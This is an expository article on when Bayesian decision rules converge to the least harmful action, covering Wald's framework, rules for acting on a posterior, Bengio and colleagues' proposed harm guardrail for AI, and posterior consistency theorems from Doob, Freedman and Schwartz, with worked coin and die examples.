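# When Bayesian Decision Rules Converge to the Least Harmful Action

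## The decision problem and the rules for choosing an action

In Bayesian decision theory, an agent must choose one of several actions, and the harm of each depends on facts about the world that the agent does not know. The agent may be a person, an institution or a computer program. It assigns a probability to each of several candidate descriptions of the world and revises the probabilities as data arrive. It uses them to forecast the harm of each action, and it acts on the forecasts. A Bayesian decision rule is a procedure for getting from the probabilities to an action. Such a rule converges to the least harmful action if an agent that follows it ends up, as data accumulate, doing what it would do if it knew the true description.

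The general form of the problem goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald. In his book *Statistical Decision Functions*, Wald (1950) described a person who must choose among several decisions, where which decision is better depends on a probability distribution that the person knows only to lie in a certain class. For example, a factory inspector must accept or reject a lot of goods. Acceptance is better if the share of defective units is below some value, and rejection is better otherwise, but checking every unit costs too much, so the inspector decides from a sample. Wald called a decision optimal relative to a distribution if no other decision is preferable when that distribution is the true one. In an earlier journal article with the same title, Wald (1949) assigned a numerical loss to every pairing of a decision with a distribution, representing the loss from making that decision when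 that distribution is true. When the concern is harm, the natural choice for this number is the probability that something bad happens.

### Models, posteriors and harm

A model is a complete probabilistic hypothesis about how data and harm arise. Some authors call it a "theory", "hypothesis" or "world-model". The true model, m₀, is the one that generates the data and the harm.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) treats harm as a yes-or-no event and lets users define what counts as harmful. The harm probability h(a, m) is the probability, according to model m, that action a leads to a harmful outcome. The paper gives one way to compute it for an agent that moves from one state of the world to another. The model gives the probability of each possible next state, and a separate specification gives the probability that the state is harmful.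 The harm probability is the product of these two probabilities, summed over all next states.

Before seeing any data the agent gives each model a prior probability p(m). After seeing data D it replaces the prior with the posterior p(m | D), which it calculates by Bayes' rule:

p(m | D) = p(m) · p(D | m) / Σ p(m′) · p(D | m′)

The factor p(D | m) is the likelihood, the probability that model m assigned to the observed data. The denominator sums over all the candidate models so that the posterior weights add up to one. With only two models, it is easier to work with odds because the denominator cancels. The posterior odds then equal the prior odds times the ratio of the likelihoods. A model with a prior of zero keeps a posterior of zero whatever the data are. An agent can therefore learn the truth only if the true model is among its candidates and has positive prior weight, a condition known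 as realisability. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a forum note on the results of Bengio and colleagues, identifies this as the condition their guarantees depend on.

The harm-minimising action a₀ is the action with the lowest harm probability under the true model. The harm gap is the difference in true harm probability between a₀ and the next best action. If the agent chooses action a, its harm regret is h(a, m₀) − h(a₀, m₀), the extra probability of harm it accepts because it does not know the true model. Regret is zero for a₀ and at least as large as the harm gap for every other action.

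Regret measures the expected loss from a rule's errors, which can be small even when errors are frequent. *Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (Manski 2019) reports a calculation by Charles Manski and Aleksey Tetenov for trials that compare two medical treatments with 145 patients in each group. If a doctor prescribes whichever treatment did better in the trial, the expected loss is greatest when the true success rates differ by about three percentage points. The doctor then picks the inferior treatment about 35 per cent of the time, but the expected loss is only about 0.01 (0.35 × 0.03). Because the treatments are nearly alike, the trial often favours the wrong one, but prescribing it does little harm.

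### A coin with two models

In an example small enough to work out by hand, an agent watches repeated tosses of a coin. It considers two models, the true one, in which the coin lands heads with probability 0.5, and a rival, in which that probability is 0.8. It starts with a prior of one half on each and must choose between two actions. Action A has harm probability 0 under the true model and 0.9 under the rival. Action B has harm probability 0.1 under both. The tosses could represent readings from a machine that is either sound or faulty, with A as running it at full power and B as running it behind a guard that carries a small risk of its own.

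The harm-minimising action is A, the harm gap is 0.1, and an agent that chooses B has a harm regret of 0.1. The agent never observes either action causing harm. It learns about the coin, and each model includes forecasts of both harm and coin tosses.

Each head multiplies the odds of the rival to the true model by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, and each tail multiplies them by 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. A head and a tail together multiply them by 0.64, so after n tosses of which exactly half are heads, the odds are 0.64 to the power n/2. The rival's posterior weight is the odds divided by one plus the odds. After eight balanced tosses, the odds are 0.168 and the rival's weight is 0.168/1.168, or 0.144.

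### Five rules for acting on a posterior

Five rules recur in the literature on this question. They use the same posterior but differ in how much models other than the leading one affect the choice of action.

- The single-model rule takes the model with the highest posterior weight, m₁, and chooses the action with the smallest h(a, m₁).
- The averaging rule chooses the action with the smallest Σ p(m | D) · h(a, m), the harm forecast averaged over all models with their posterior weights.
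- The joint-score rule scores each action by the largest product of posterior weight and predicted harm that any model yields, and chooses the action with the lowest score.
- The most-alarming-model rule finds, for each action, the model with the largest such product, and then compares actions by that model's own harm forecast, without the weight.
- The credible-set rule keeps only the models whose posterior weight is high enough, and chooses the action whose worst forecast among them is the mildest.

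Manski (2019), in *Econometrics For Decision Making*, calls the single-model rule as-if optimisation, because the user estimates one model and then acts as if the estimate were accurate. He gives "plug-in" and "two-step" decision making as synonyms. He describes the rule as widespread in econometrics, with some heuristic appeal when the user knows that the model has the right form and less when it may be wrong. The estimate need not come from a posterior. Many users choose the model with the highest likelihood, which is also the model with the highest posterior probability when the priors are equal.

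The averaging rule has a justification that holds at any sample size. Suppose an agent must fix a complete plan in advance that specifies which action to take after every possible set of data, and wants the plan with the lowest expected harm when the prior gives the probability of each model. Manski points out in his paper on statistical inference that the agent doesn't need to search through all such plans. The agent can instead wait for the data, compute the posterior, and choose the action with the lowest average harm under it. But if the prior is a poor guide to which models turn out to be true, the plan is optimal only according to the agent's own beliefs.

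In the coin example, the averaging rule assigns action A a predicted harm of 0.9 times the rival's weight and action B a constant predicted harm of 0.1. It switches to A once the rival's weight drops below 1/9, or about 0.111. For balanced data, this happens between the eighth and tenth tosses.

| Tosses, half of them heads | Weight of the rival | Average predicted harm of A | Average predicted harm of B | Averaging rule | Single-model rule |
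|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.450 | 0.1 | B | tie between models |
| 2 | 0.390 | 0.351 | 0.1 | B | A |
| 4 | 0.291 | 0.262 | 0.1 | B | A |
| 6 | 0.208 | 0.187 | 0.1 | B | A |
| 8 | 0.144 | 0.129 | 0.1 | B | A |
| 10 | 0.097 | 0.087 | 0.1 | A | A |

The single-model rule reaches the right action eight tosses earlier, which is an advantage only because the coin happens to be fair. After one head and one tail, the rival model still has a weight of 0.39, but the rule ignores it. If the coin were instead the 0.8 one, two tosses would include at least one tail with probability 0.36, and the agent would then take an action with a harm probability of 0.9. Its overall harm probability after two tosses would be 0.388, compared with 0.025 if the coin is fair. The average over the equal prior is about 0.21. The averaging rule chooses B whatever the two tosses show, so its harm probability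 is 0.1.

*Optimal Policy With Noisy Sufficient Statistics* (2026) finds the same weakness in economic policy, where a policymaker must decide how far to move a policy using noisy, normally distributed estimates. The paper reports that the plug-in rule is common in applied work and is sometimes too aggressive because it does not account for statistical uncertainty. It compares this rule with a more cautious one which, when there is a single policy instrument, scales the plug-in action down by a factor that depends on how noisy the estimates are. The plug-in action is at least as likely as the cautious one to leave matters worse than doing nothing. In simulations based on monetary policy, the plug-in rule had high average losses because of a small number of very bad outcomes.

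### The proposal to heed any plausible warning

The averaging rule can also choose an action that one model predicts is very likely to cause harm. Suppose ten models have equal posterior weight, and nine predict no harm from action A while the tenth predicts harm with probability 0.9. The average is 0.09, just under the 0.1 for action B, so the agent chooses A. If the tenth model is the true one, the agent has chosen an action with a 0.9 probability of harm.

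Interest in rules that respond to the tenth model grew out of work on AI safety. In February 2024 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, proposed an AI system that rejects an action if any plausible hypothesis predicts that it will do serious harm. He was worried about systems that commit to one hypothesis. Training a neural network to fit data or earn reward tends to produce such a system, because the training objective doesn't require it to consider other explanations that fit equally well. The system can then be confidently wrong. He added that more data will not always help, because several causal explanations can fit even infinitely many passive observations.

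Bengio's alternative keeps a distribution over hypotheses. He suggests a prior that favours hypotheses with short descriptions, for example one proportional to 2 to the power −L for a description of length L. Bayes' rule then reweights the hypotheses by how well they explain the data. The safety argument assumes that the correct hypothesis is among the plausible ones. If the correct hypothesis predicts harm from an action, then at least one plausible hypothesis does, so an agent that finds no plausible hypothesis predicting harm can go ahead. In practice, the system would look for a hypothesis H for which the joint probability of H and harm, given the action, the context and the data, exceeds a threshold. That joint probability is the posterior weight of H times the probability of harm under H, which is the product in the joint-score rule. As data accumulate, fewer hypotheses stay plausible,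 and Bengio expects their number to shrink exponentially in general.

The argument depends on the system considering the correct hypothesis, and Bengio regards missing it as the serious danger. A system that overlooks a good hypothesis may approve an action that the hypothesis would have ruled out, whereas one that wrongly treats a bad hypothesis as plausible only refuses some safe actions. Drawing more samples from the system's neural network does not reveal the omission, because the network gives the missing hypothesis almost no probability and so almost never produces it. Bengio proposes searching more widely than the network's estimates would suggest and including theories that people have already written down.

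Bengio and colleagues turned the proposal into theorems later the same year. They explain the idea with a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data equally well. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which. Averaging the members' forecasts of harm is like taking a vote, which the correct member may lose. But the most worried member's forecast is always at least as high as the correct member's. Since real theories are not equally plausible, the paper also uses their posterior weights, and the joint-score, most-alarming-model and credible-set rules are three ways of doing so.

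Bengio's programme involves a second kind of convergence, which is easy to confuse with learning from data. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, the post that introduced the paper, Bengio stressed that estimates can approach the exact Bayesian posterior for the data at hand as computing power grows, without any more data. In the coin example, the agent has the exact posterior from the start, but after eight balanced tosses that posterior still leads the averaging rule to the wrong action, and only more tosses can change that.

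### A maximum over models, a minimum over actions

The "arg max" of posterior weight times predicted harm in this literature's formulas is taken over theories, so it does not select the most harmful action. In the result of Bengio and colleagues, the action is part of the context, which stays fixed during the search over theories. The search finds a worrying but plausible theory about that action. The agent repeats the search for each action it is considering, then compares the actions and looks for the smallest resulting value.

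Bengio and colleagues mostly use the number as a guardrail. The system blocks any action whose number is above a threshold, and another process chooses among the rest. A minimising rule instead uses the same forecasts to pick the action with the lowest number. It always returns one action (or a tie), whereas a guardrail can leave several actions open, or none.

The direction of the comparison between actions matters because the theorems that lead an agent minimising predicted harm to the least harmful action would lead an agent maximising it to the most harmful one. Data make the harm forecasts accurate whichever way the agent uses them. Suppose an agent with the coin's posterior chose the action with the highest average predicted harm. It would choose A as long as the rival's weight stayed above one ninth. On balanced data it would switch to B at the tenth toss, because by then B has the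 higher forecast, and from then on it would choose the more harmful action with growing confidence.

### What it means to converge

A fair coin seldom gives exactly five heads in ten tosses, so the balanced sequence in the table is an idealisation. With six heads, the odds of the rival are 0.43, its weight is 0.30, and the averaging rule still chooses B. The chosen action is random because the data are random, so anyone claiming that it converges has to specify in what sense.

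The most demanding version of convergence requires the agent to choose the same harm-minimising action every time from some point on. A weaker version requires only that the harm regret tend to zero. The two are equivalent if there are finitely many actions and the harm gap is positive, because regret is then either zero or at least as large as the gap. They are not equivalent when the actions form a continuum. For example, a doctor who sets a dose may get closer to the best dose every year, with regret tending to zero, and never prescribe it exactly. They are also not equivalent when two actions tie for least harmful, since an agent can alternate between them forever with zero regret.

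Each version can hold almost surely or in probability. Almost sure convergence means that, with probability one, the agent's choices settle down (or its regret tends to zero) over an infinite run of data. Convergence in probability means that the probability of a wrong choice at a given time, or of a regret above any fixed level, tends to zero as the data accumulate. For the averaging rule and the fair coin, the probability that the agent chooses A is 0.36 after eight tosses, 0.62 after ten and 0.998 after a hundred.

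Almost sure convergence implies convergence in probability, but not the reverse. For example, if an agent errs at step n with probability 1/n, independently of its other steps, its error probability tends to zero, and it makes only about 14 errors on average over the first million steps. But the sum of 1/n over all steps is infinite, so with probability one the agent never stops making errors. If the error probability were 1/n² instead, the sum would be finite, and with probability one the agent would eventually stop making errors.

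The type of convergence matters for an agent whose errors can kill people. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a thesis on agents that learn by acting, distinguishes four types. The gap between the agent's expected reward and the best achievable can vanish almost surely, in mean, in probability, or only in its average over time. Because the gap is bounded, vanishing in mean is equivalent to vanishing in probability. The same holds for harm regret, which lies between zero and one. According to the thesis, convergence in mean permits infinitely many bad mistakes as long as their probability tends to zero, and convergence of the time average permits them as long as they take up a vanishing share of the time. For example, an agent that makes mistakes exactly at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on makes 20 in the first million steps and never stops making them, but its average regret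 tends to zero.

Manski calls a rule pointwise consistent if its regret tends to zero in every possible state of nature, and uniformly consistent if its maximum regret across all states tends to zero. The two properties agree when there are only two candidate coins, but they can differ when there are infinitely many. Suppose that, besides the fair coin, the agent considers a rival with heads probability 0.5 + 1/k for every whole number k from 3 upwards, and that each rival gives action A a harm probability of 0.9. Enough tosses will reveal the true model, whichever it is, but no fixed number is enough for all of them, because some rivals will be so close to fair that their data look almost exactly like a fair coin's. An agent that has learned to choose A on such data will also choose it under those rivals, with a regret of 0.8.

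## Why the posterior settles on the true model

An agent that follows any of the five rules needs a posterior that moves towards the true model. Bengio and colleagues state a theorem that gives conditions for this. It has four premises:

- The agent considers finitely many models, or infinitely many that it could number 1, 2, 3 and so on (a countable class).
- The observations are independent draws from one distribution, the one that the true model describes.
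- The models are distinct, meaning that no two of them give the same probabilities to all observations.
- The true model has positive prior weight.

Under these premises, the posterior weight of the true model tends to one with probability one, so the weight of every other model tends to zero. From some point on, the true model's weight stays above one half and is therefore higher than any other model's.

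### The log posterior ratio as a random walk

One proof compares the true model m₀ with a single rival m. Each observation z multiplies the posterior odds of m₀ to m by p(z | m₀)/p(z | m). Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum over the observations:

log [p(m₀ | D) / p(m | D)] = log [p(m₀) / p(m)] + Σ log [p(z | m₀) / p(z | m)]

The terms of the sum are independent and have the same distribution, so the log ratio is a random walk that starts at the log of the prior odds. Its average step is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the rival from the true model, where the sum runs over all possible observations:

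KL(m₀, m) = Σ p(z | m₀) · log [p(z | m₀) / p(z | m)]

The divergence is positive for any two distinct models because log x ≤ x − 1, with equality only at x = 1. Setting x = p(z | m)/p(z | m₀) and averaging over the true distribution gives −KL(m₀, m) ≤ 0, with equality only if the two models agree on every observation. By the law of large numbers, the log ratio after n observations is close to n times the divergence, so it grows without limit and the rival's odds tend to zero.

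In the coin example, a head changes the log ratio by log(0.5/0.8), or −0.470, and a tail changes it by log(0.5/0.2), or 0.916. A fair coin gives both equally often, so the average step is 0.223 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). After 100 tosses the log ratio is about 22 on average, or odds of about 2 in 10 billion for the rival. The sum of 100 steps has a standard deviation of 6.9, but even two standard deviations below the average, the log ratio is about 8.5 and the rival's weight is about 0.0002. Because the divergence is not symmetric, the posterior would move towards the 0.8 coin at 0.193 nats per toss if that coin were the true one, so the agent would need slightly more data.

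If there are finitely many rivals, the proof is now complete, because the sum of finitely many odds that each tend to zero also tends to zero. But the sum of infinitely many such odds could stay large. The mathematician Jean Ville published an inequality in 1939 that deals with this case. It applies to any non-negative quantity that does not rise on average from one step to the next. The probability that such a quantity ever reaches k times its starting value is at most 1/k.

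When the true model is a fair coin, each toss multiplies the odds of the rival 0.8 coin by 1.6 or 0.4. These factors average exactly 1, so the expected odds stay the same after each toss. The same is true of the combined odds of any group of rivals. Because the prior weights add up to one, we can set aside finitely many rivals so that the rest have as little combined prior weight as we like. Suppose the rest start with combined odds of one in a million. The probability that these odds ever reach one in a thousand is then at most one in a thousand. The odds of the finitely many rivals we set aside tend to zero by the random-walk argument. Repeating the argument with smaller and smaller remainders shows that the total odds of all rivals tend to zero with probability one.

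### Doob's martingale proof

Bengio and colleagues instead use a theorem that the mathematician Joseph Doob published in 1949. Doob only outlined a proof, and Miller (2018) supplies the details in *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem*.

The proof treats the true model as if it were drawn at random from the prior and then used to generate the data. The posterior weight of any given model is then a martingale, meaning that its expected next value equals its present value. For example, the agent with equal weights on the two coins expects a head with probability 0.65. A head would raise the weight of the 0.8 coin to 0.615, and a tail would lower it to 0.286. The average of these, weighted by 0.65 and 0.35, is 0.5, the coin's current weight.

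The posterior probability of each model is a martingale that stays between zero and one, so it converges with probability one. Its limit is the probability of the model given the infinite sequence of data. That sequence determines which model produced it, because the frequency of every event converges to its probability under that model, and any two distinct models assign different probabilities to at least one event. So the limit is one for the model that was drawn and zero for all the others.

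This shows that the posterior converges to the right model with probability one when the prior picks the model. The agent wants to know whether it converges for the model that is actually true. Let c(m) be the probability that the posterior converges to m when m generates the data. Doob's result then amounts to the equation

Σ p(m) · c(m) = 1

The prior weights add up to one and no c(m) is above one, so c(m) must equal one for every model with positive prior weight. For example, if a model with a prior weight of 0.01 had a c(m) of one half, the weighted sum of the c(m) values could not exceed 0.995. In a countable class, convergence for "almost every model under the prior" therefore includes the true model if it has positive prior weight.

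### What fails without each premise

If the true model has a prior weight of zero, the posterior may never settle. Bengio and colleagues give an example with a fair coin and an agent that considers only two coins, with equal and opposite biases. If these have heads probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 and equal prior weight, each head multiplies the odds of the first to the second by 4 and each tail divides them by 4. Because the true coin is fair, the log odds follow a random walk with no drift. A lead of four heads gives odds of 256 to 1 for the first coin, and a lead of four tails gives the same odds for the second. With probability one, the walk goes arbitrarily far in both directions, so the agent becomes nearly certain of each wrong model again and again. A later section covers agents whose candidate models are all false.

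If two models give the same probabilities to all observations, every step of the log ratio between them is zero and their odds stay at the prior odds. Chan, Sandholtz and Yousefi (2026) face this problem in *Uncertainty Quantification in Data-Driven Inverse Optimization via Bayesian Inference*, where they infer what someone is trying to minimise from noisy records of that person's decisions. Doubling all the coefficients of the objective leaves the best decision unchanged, so no number of decisions can reveal the coefficients' scale. They therefore allow only coefficient vectors of length one, and prove under standard identifiability conditions that the posterior concentrates on the true vector.

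If the observations are not independent draws from one distribution, the posterior can stop moving toward the true model, for example when two models disagree only about the first observation.

### Why uncountable classes are harder

Many models have a parameter that can take any value in a range, such as a coin's probability of heads, which could be anything between 0 and 1. A uniform prior gives each individual value, including the true one, a weight of zero. Posterior concentration therefore has to mean that the posterior weight of every neighbourhood of the true value tends to one.

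Doob's theorem still holds in this setting, but the last step of the argument fails. The sum over models becomes an integral, and an integral does not change if c(m) drops to zero at a single point or on any other set with prior probability zero. So the posterior converges for all models outside some such set, but the true model may be inside it.

Whether this is a serious limitation depends on where the true model comes from. David Freedman, in *On the Asymptotic Behavior of Bayes' Estimates in the Discrete Case* (1963), called Doob's result completely satisfactory if nature draws the parameter at random with known probabilities. If the true parameter is fixed and the prior is only a convenient choice, knowing where the method fails becomes important. Miller defends the theorem for models with finitely many parameters because, if the prior density is positive everywhere, the exceptional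 set also has zero volume in the ordinary sense. But he accepts that the theorem does not show whether a particular point is in the set, and that the set can be very large when there are infinitely many parameters.

Freedman showed that if an observation has finitely many possible values, as with a coin or an ordinary die, the posterior concentrates on the truth exactly when the prior gives positive weight to every neighbourhood of the truth. An agent with a uniform prior over a coin's bias will therefore learn the bias, whatever it is.

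### Priors that lead away from the truth

Giving every neighbourhood of the truth positive prior weight does not guarantee that the posterior settles on the truth when an observation can take infinitely many values. *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* (Kleijn, 2016) describes a construction that Freedman published in 1965, and the example here is a simple one based on it. An agent rolls a die with infinitely many faces, where face k comes up with probability 2^(−k). For each k, the agent considers a die, candidate k, that is the same except that face k never comes up and the other faces come up more often to compensate. It also considers a badly wrong die, Q, on which each face is a quarter as likely as the one before. Q has a prior weight of one half, and the other candidates share the rest. The true die has a prior weight of zero, but candidate k gets closer to it as k grows,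 so every neighbourhood of the truth has positive prior weight.

The first roll of face k permanently rules out candidate k. After 1,000 rolls, the data have typically eliminated the candidates up to about k = 8. Q remains possible because it allows every face, but its log-likelihood has fallen by 0.288 nats per roll relative to the true die's. Its likelihood is now about e^(−288) times that of the true die.

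The prior weights determine where the posterior then converges. If candidate k has a weight proportional to 2^(−k), the surviving candidates near k = 9 have weights of about one in a thousand, which is vastly more than e^(−288), and the posterior moves towards the true die. If the weights are proportional to e^(−4^k), the ninth candidate starts with a weight of about e^(−262,000) and the later ones with far less. Q's posterior weight then tends to one, so the agent becomes certain of a false model and will act on its predictions about harm.

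Freedman (1963) also proved a stronger result. If infinitely many values have positive probability under the truth, then for any false distribution there is a prior that gives weight to every neighbourhood of the truth and still leads the posterior to the false distribution. Diaconis and Freedman (1986), in *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates*, describe a case where the truth is a geometric distribution with parameter 1/4 and the posterior settles on the one with parameter 3/4. Freedman traced the problem to the tails. The agent has seen only finitely many faces at any point, so its beliefs about the rest depend on the prior.

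Bayesians tended to reply that nobody would use such a prior. Diaconis and Freedman answered with priors that practising Bayesians had proposed. In one example, each measurement is an unknown quantity θ plus a random error whose distribution is also unknown. The prior on θ is normal. The prior on the error distribution is a symmetric version of the Dirichlet prior, a standard prior over distributions, centred on the heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution. For some symmetric error distributions with three peaks, the estimate of θ never settles, although the sample mean and median both converge to the true value. With a large sample, the estimate is about equally likely to be near a point a fixed distance above the truth or near a point the same distance below it.

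The estimate behaves almost as if the errors had a Cauchy distribution, so it lies close to a θ that minimises the average of log(1 + (X − θ)²), where X is a measurement. Suppose the true θ is zero and the errors are +2 and −2 equally often. The average is then lowest at about 1.73 and −1.73, and zero is a local peak. Small chance imbalances in the data determine which of the two low points the estimate is near. Smoothing the two-valued errors gives the three-peaked distribution in the theorem.

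Seemingly minor choices can decide whether a prior leads to the truth. For dice with infinitely many faces, "stick-breaking" priors, which give face 1 a random share of the total probability, face 2 a random share of what is left, and so on, are consistent, meaning that they lead to the truth whatever it is. But *On Inconsistent Bayes Estimates in the Discrete Case* (Freedman and Diaconis, 1983) showed that mixing such a prior with one that puts all its weight on a single distribution can make it inconsistent. Flat priors can fail too. *Consistency of Bayes estimates for nonparametric regression* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1998) studied the prediction of a response from a long list of yes-or-no characteristics. One family of priors, built from normal distributions, was consistent for every true relationship, but replacing the normal distributions with flat ones usually made the priors inconsistent.

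### Schwartz's condition

Schwartz (1965), in *On Bayes Procedures*, found conditions that guarantee convergence for a particular true model. Let U be a neighbourhood of the truth. The theorem has two main premises:

- For every δ > 0, the prior gives positive weight to the models whose Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth is below δ.
- There are statistical tests that separate the truth from all models outside U. As the sample grows, the probability that the test rejects the truth when it is true tends to zero, and so does the largest probability, over all models outside U, that the test accepts the truth when that model is the true one.

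The posterior weight of U then tends to one with probability one.

In the proof, the posterior weight outside U is a fraction. Let R(m) be the likelihood of model m divided by the likelihood of the true model. The numerator is the integral of R(m), weighted by the prior, over the models outside U, and the denominator is the same integral over all models.

The first premise stops the denominator from shrinking too fast. If a model's divergence from the truth is below δ, log R(m) falls by less than δ per observation on average, so R(m) eventually stays above e^(−nδ). Since such models have positive prior weight, the denominator also eventually stays above e^(−nδ).

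The second premise makes the numerator shrink quickly. Schwartz divides the data into blocks, applies a test to each block and averages the results, which brings both error probabilities below e^(−nr) for some r > 0. When the true model generates the data, the test therefore rejects it with probability at most e^(−nr). On data where the test accepts the true model, the expected numerator equals the prior-weighted probability that models outside U would produce such data, which is also at most e^(−nr). The numerator therefore eventually stays below e^(−nr/2). If δ is less than r/2, the fraction tends to zero exponentially fast.

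The infinite die fails the first premise. Candidate k gives zero probability to a face that the true die sometimes shows, so its divergence from the truth is infinite, even though its other probabilities are almost right. Q has the smallest divergence of any candidate, 0.288. If the die had finitely many faces, all with positive probability, a candidate with nearly the right probabilities would also have a small divergence.

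The second premise is often easier to meet. If U consists of the models that give some observable event nearly the right probability, counting how often the event occurs is a sufficient test. Kleijn notes that the error probabilities of this test fall exponentially. For such a neighbourhood, the condition on the prior is enough.

Schwartz's conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The infinite die with prior weights proportional to 2^(−k) violates the first condition, but its posterior still converges to the truth. Kleijn gives a more natural case, in which the data fall in an interval of known width but unknown position. Any shift of the interval leaves some possible observations outside it, which makes the divergence infinite, but the posterior still converges to the right position.

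### How fast the posterior concentrates

With finitely many models, the random walk implies that each rival's odds shrink roughly like e^(−n·KL), so the rival with the smallest divergence is the last to disappear. In the coin example, the odds shrink roughly like e^(−0.223n).

An infinite class may have no common rate. The rivals from the end of the previous section have heads probability 0.5 + 1/k, and their divergence from the fair coin is close to 2/k² when k is large. The agent needs about 11 times as many tosses to dismiss the 0.6 coin as to dismiss the 0.8 coin, and about 1,100 times as many for the 0.51 coin. Bengio and colleagues do not derive a rate for their theorem, but they point out that one would follow from the central limit theorem if the variances of the steps were finite and had a common bound.

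For models with a continuous parameter, the usual measure of how fast the posterior converges is its width. *The Bayesian Way* (Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes, 2025) works through a case with an exact answer, in which the data are normal with unknown mean θ and variance 1, and the prior on θ is normal with variance τ². After n observations, the posterior is also normal, with variance 1/(1/τ² + n). The prior counts for as much as 1/τ² observations, so its influence fades as n grows. With τ = 1, the standard deviation of the posterior is 0.1 after 99 observations and 0.01 after 9,999.

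The Bernstein–von Mises theorem extends this pattern to smooth models with finitely many parameters, provided that the prior has a positive, continuous density near the truth. After a large number n of observations, the posterior is approximately normal. With one parameter, its variance is about 1/(n·I), where I is the Fisher information, a measure of how much one observation reveals about the parameter. The spread therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as much data. For a fair coin's probability of heads, I is 4, so the standard deviation is about 0.05 after 100 tosses and 0.005 after 10,000.

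The exponential rate and the root-n rate come from the same random walk. A model whose parameter is a small distance d from the truth has a divergence from the true model of about I·d²/2, where I is the Fisher information. After n observations, its likelihood is therefore about e^(−n·I·d²/2) times the true model's. At a fixed distance, this ratio falls exponentially with n, but models within about 1/√(n·I) of the truth are still plausible after n observations.

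For dice with finitely many faces, *On the Uniform Consistency of Bayes Estimates for Multinomial Probabilities* (1990) gives bounds that hold for every possible sequence of rolls. If the prior gives enough weight to all reasonable regions of the parameter space, the posterior concentrates near the observed proportions. No result this general is available for models with very many parameters, and Diaconis and Freedman warn that in such problems the data may overwhelm the prior only very slowly, or never.

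## From a concentrated posterior to the right action

The agent chooses an action by comparing forecasts of harm. Even if its posterior concentrates on the true model, those forecasts must also become accurate enough to put the actions in the right order. For the averaging rule and a countable class of models, the proof is only a few lines long.

### One bound for every action

Suppose the true model m₀ has posterior weight 1 − ε, so that its rivals share the remaining ε. Let H(a) be the harm of action a averaged over the posterior. The true model contributes (1 − ε) · h(a, m₀) to this average. The rivals contribute between 0 and ε, because every harm probability lies between 0 and 1. Therefore

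(1 − ε) · h(a, m₀) ≤ H(a) ≤ (1 − ε) · h(a, m₀) + ε

and H(a) differs from the true harm probability by at most ε. The bound is the same for every action, so it holds for all of them at once, even if there are infinitely many.

Now let â be the action that the averaging rule chooses, so that H(â) is no higher than H(a₀). Applying the left half of the bound to â and the right half to a₀ gives

(1 − ε) · h(â, m₀) ≤ H(â) ≤ H(a₀) ≤ (1 − ε) · h(a₀, m₀) + ε

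Dividing by 1 − ε shows that the harm regret of â is at most ε/(1 − ε), which is the posterior odds against the true model. If there are finitely many actions and only one is best, every other action has a regret of at least the harm gap g. The averaging rule must therefore choose a₀ once the odds against the true model fall below g, which means ε < g/(1 + g). Under the premises of the concentration theorem that Bengio and colleagues state, ε tends to zero with probability one, so the agent always chooses a₀ from some point on.

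In the coin example the gap is 0.1 and the threshold is 1/11, or about 0.091. On balanced data the rival's weight first falls below this at the twelfth toss, so the bound guarantees action A from then on. The rule switches to A two tosses earlier because the rival's forecasts of 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B are less extreme than the bound allows for. With forecasts of 1 and 0, the rule would switch when the rival's weight was exactly 1/11, so no higher threshold works for all rivals.

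The single-model rule needs no gap. Once m₀ has the largest posterior weight, which any ε below one half guarantees, the rule minimises h(a, m₀) itself and chooses a₀. But the averaging rule can choose a₀ sooner. Suppose the true model has weight 0.3, a second model has 0.3 and a third has 0.4. Action B has harm probability 0.1 under all three, while action A has 0 under the first two and 0.2 under the third. The single-model rule uses the third model and chooses B. The averaging rule gives A a harm probability of 0.08, compared with 0.1 for B, and correctly chooses A.

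The agent cannot calculate ε because it doesn't know which model is true, but it can apply the same inequality to the leading model. If the odds against that model are smaller than the gap between its best and second-best actions, the averaging rule and the single-model rule choose the same action. The agent then knows that its remaining doubts don't affect its choice, though the choice can still be wrong if the leading model is false.

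### Models with a continuous parameter

When the models form a continuum, the true model usually has a posterior weight of zero and the bound above is useless. Shapiro, Zhou and Lin (2021), in *Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization*, deal with this by dividing the models into those near the truth and those far from it. For harm between 0 and 1, the error in H(a) is at most the sum of two terms:

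- the largest difference between the true harm probability and the forecast of any near model
- the posterior weight of the far models.

Posterior concentration makes the second term vanish for any fixed neighbourhood of the truth. The first term is small when the neighbourhood is small, provided the harm probability changes continuously with the parameter.

If the probability of harm is not continuous in the parameter, an agent can learn the parameter to any precision and still choose the more harmful action. Suppose it has a uniform prior over a coin's probability of heads, and the coin is in fact fair. Action A causes harm with probability 0.9 if the coin is exactly fair and never otherwise, while action B always causes harm with probability 0.1. The posterior concentrates around 0.5 but still gives the single value 0.5 probability zero. The agent therefore calculates an average harm of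 0 for A after any amount of data, and always chooses A, with a regret of 0.8. Shapiro and colleagues state their lemma for upper semi-continuous functions, which can jump upwards at a single point, as the harm of A does at 0.5. The lemma therefore needs full continuity.

### Infinitely many actions

If the actions also form a continuum, such as doses of a drug, there is no next best action and hence no harm gap. The argmax continuous mapping theorem provides a substitute. Sood and Best (2025), in *Frequentist Persuasion*, quote a version for maximising payoffs. For minimising harm, it has two conditions:

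- Uniform convergence: the largest forecast error over all actions tends to zero.
- A well-separated minimum: outside any neighbourhood of a₀, the true harm probability exceeds that of a₀ by at least some positive amount d, which may depend on the neighbourhood.

The chosen action then converges to a₀. For any neighbourhood of a₀, there is some d > 0 such that every action outside it has harm of at least h(a₀, m₀) + d under m₀. Once every forecast error is below d/2, the forecast for a₀ is less than h(a₀, m₀) + d/2 and the forecast for every action outside the neighbourhood is greater than that, so the agent must choose an action inside. Here d replaces the harm gap, but a smaller neighbourhood may have a smaller d and so require more data.

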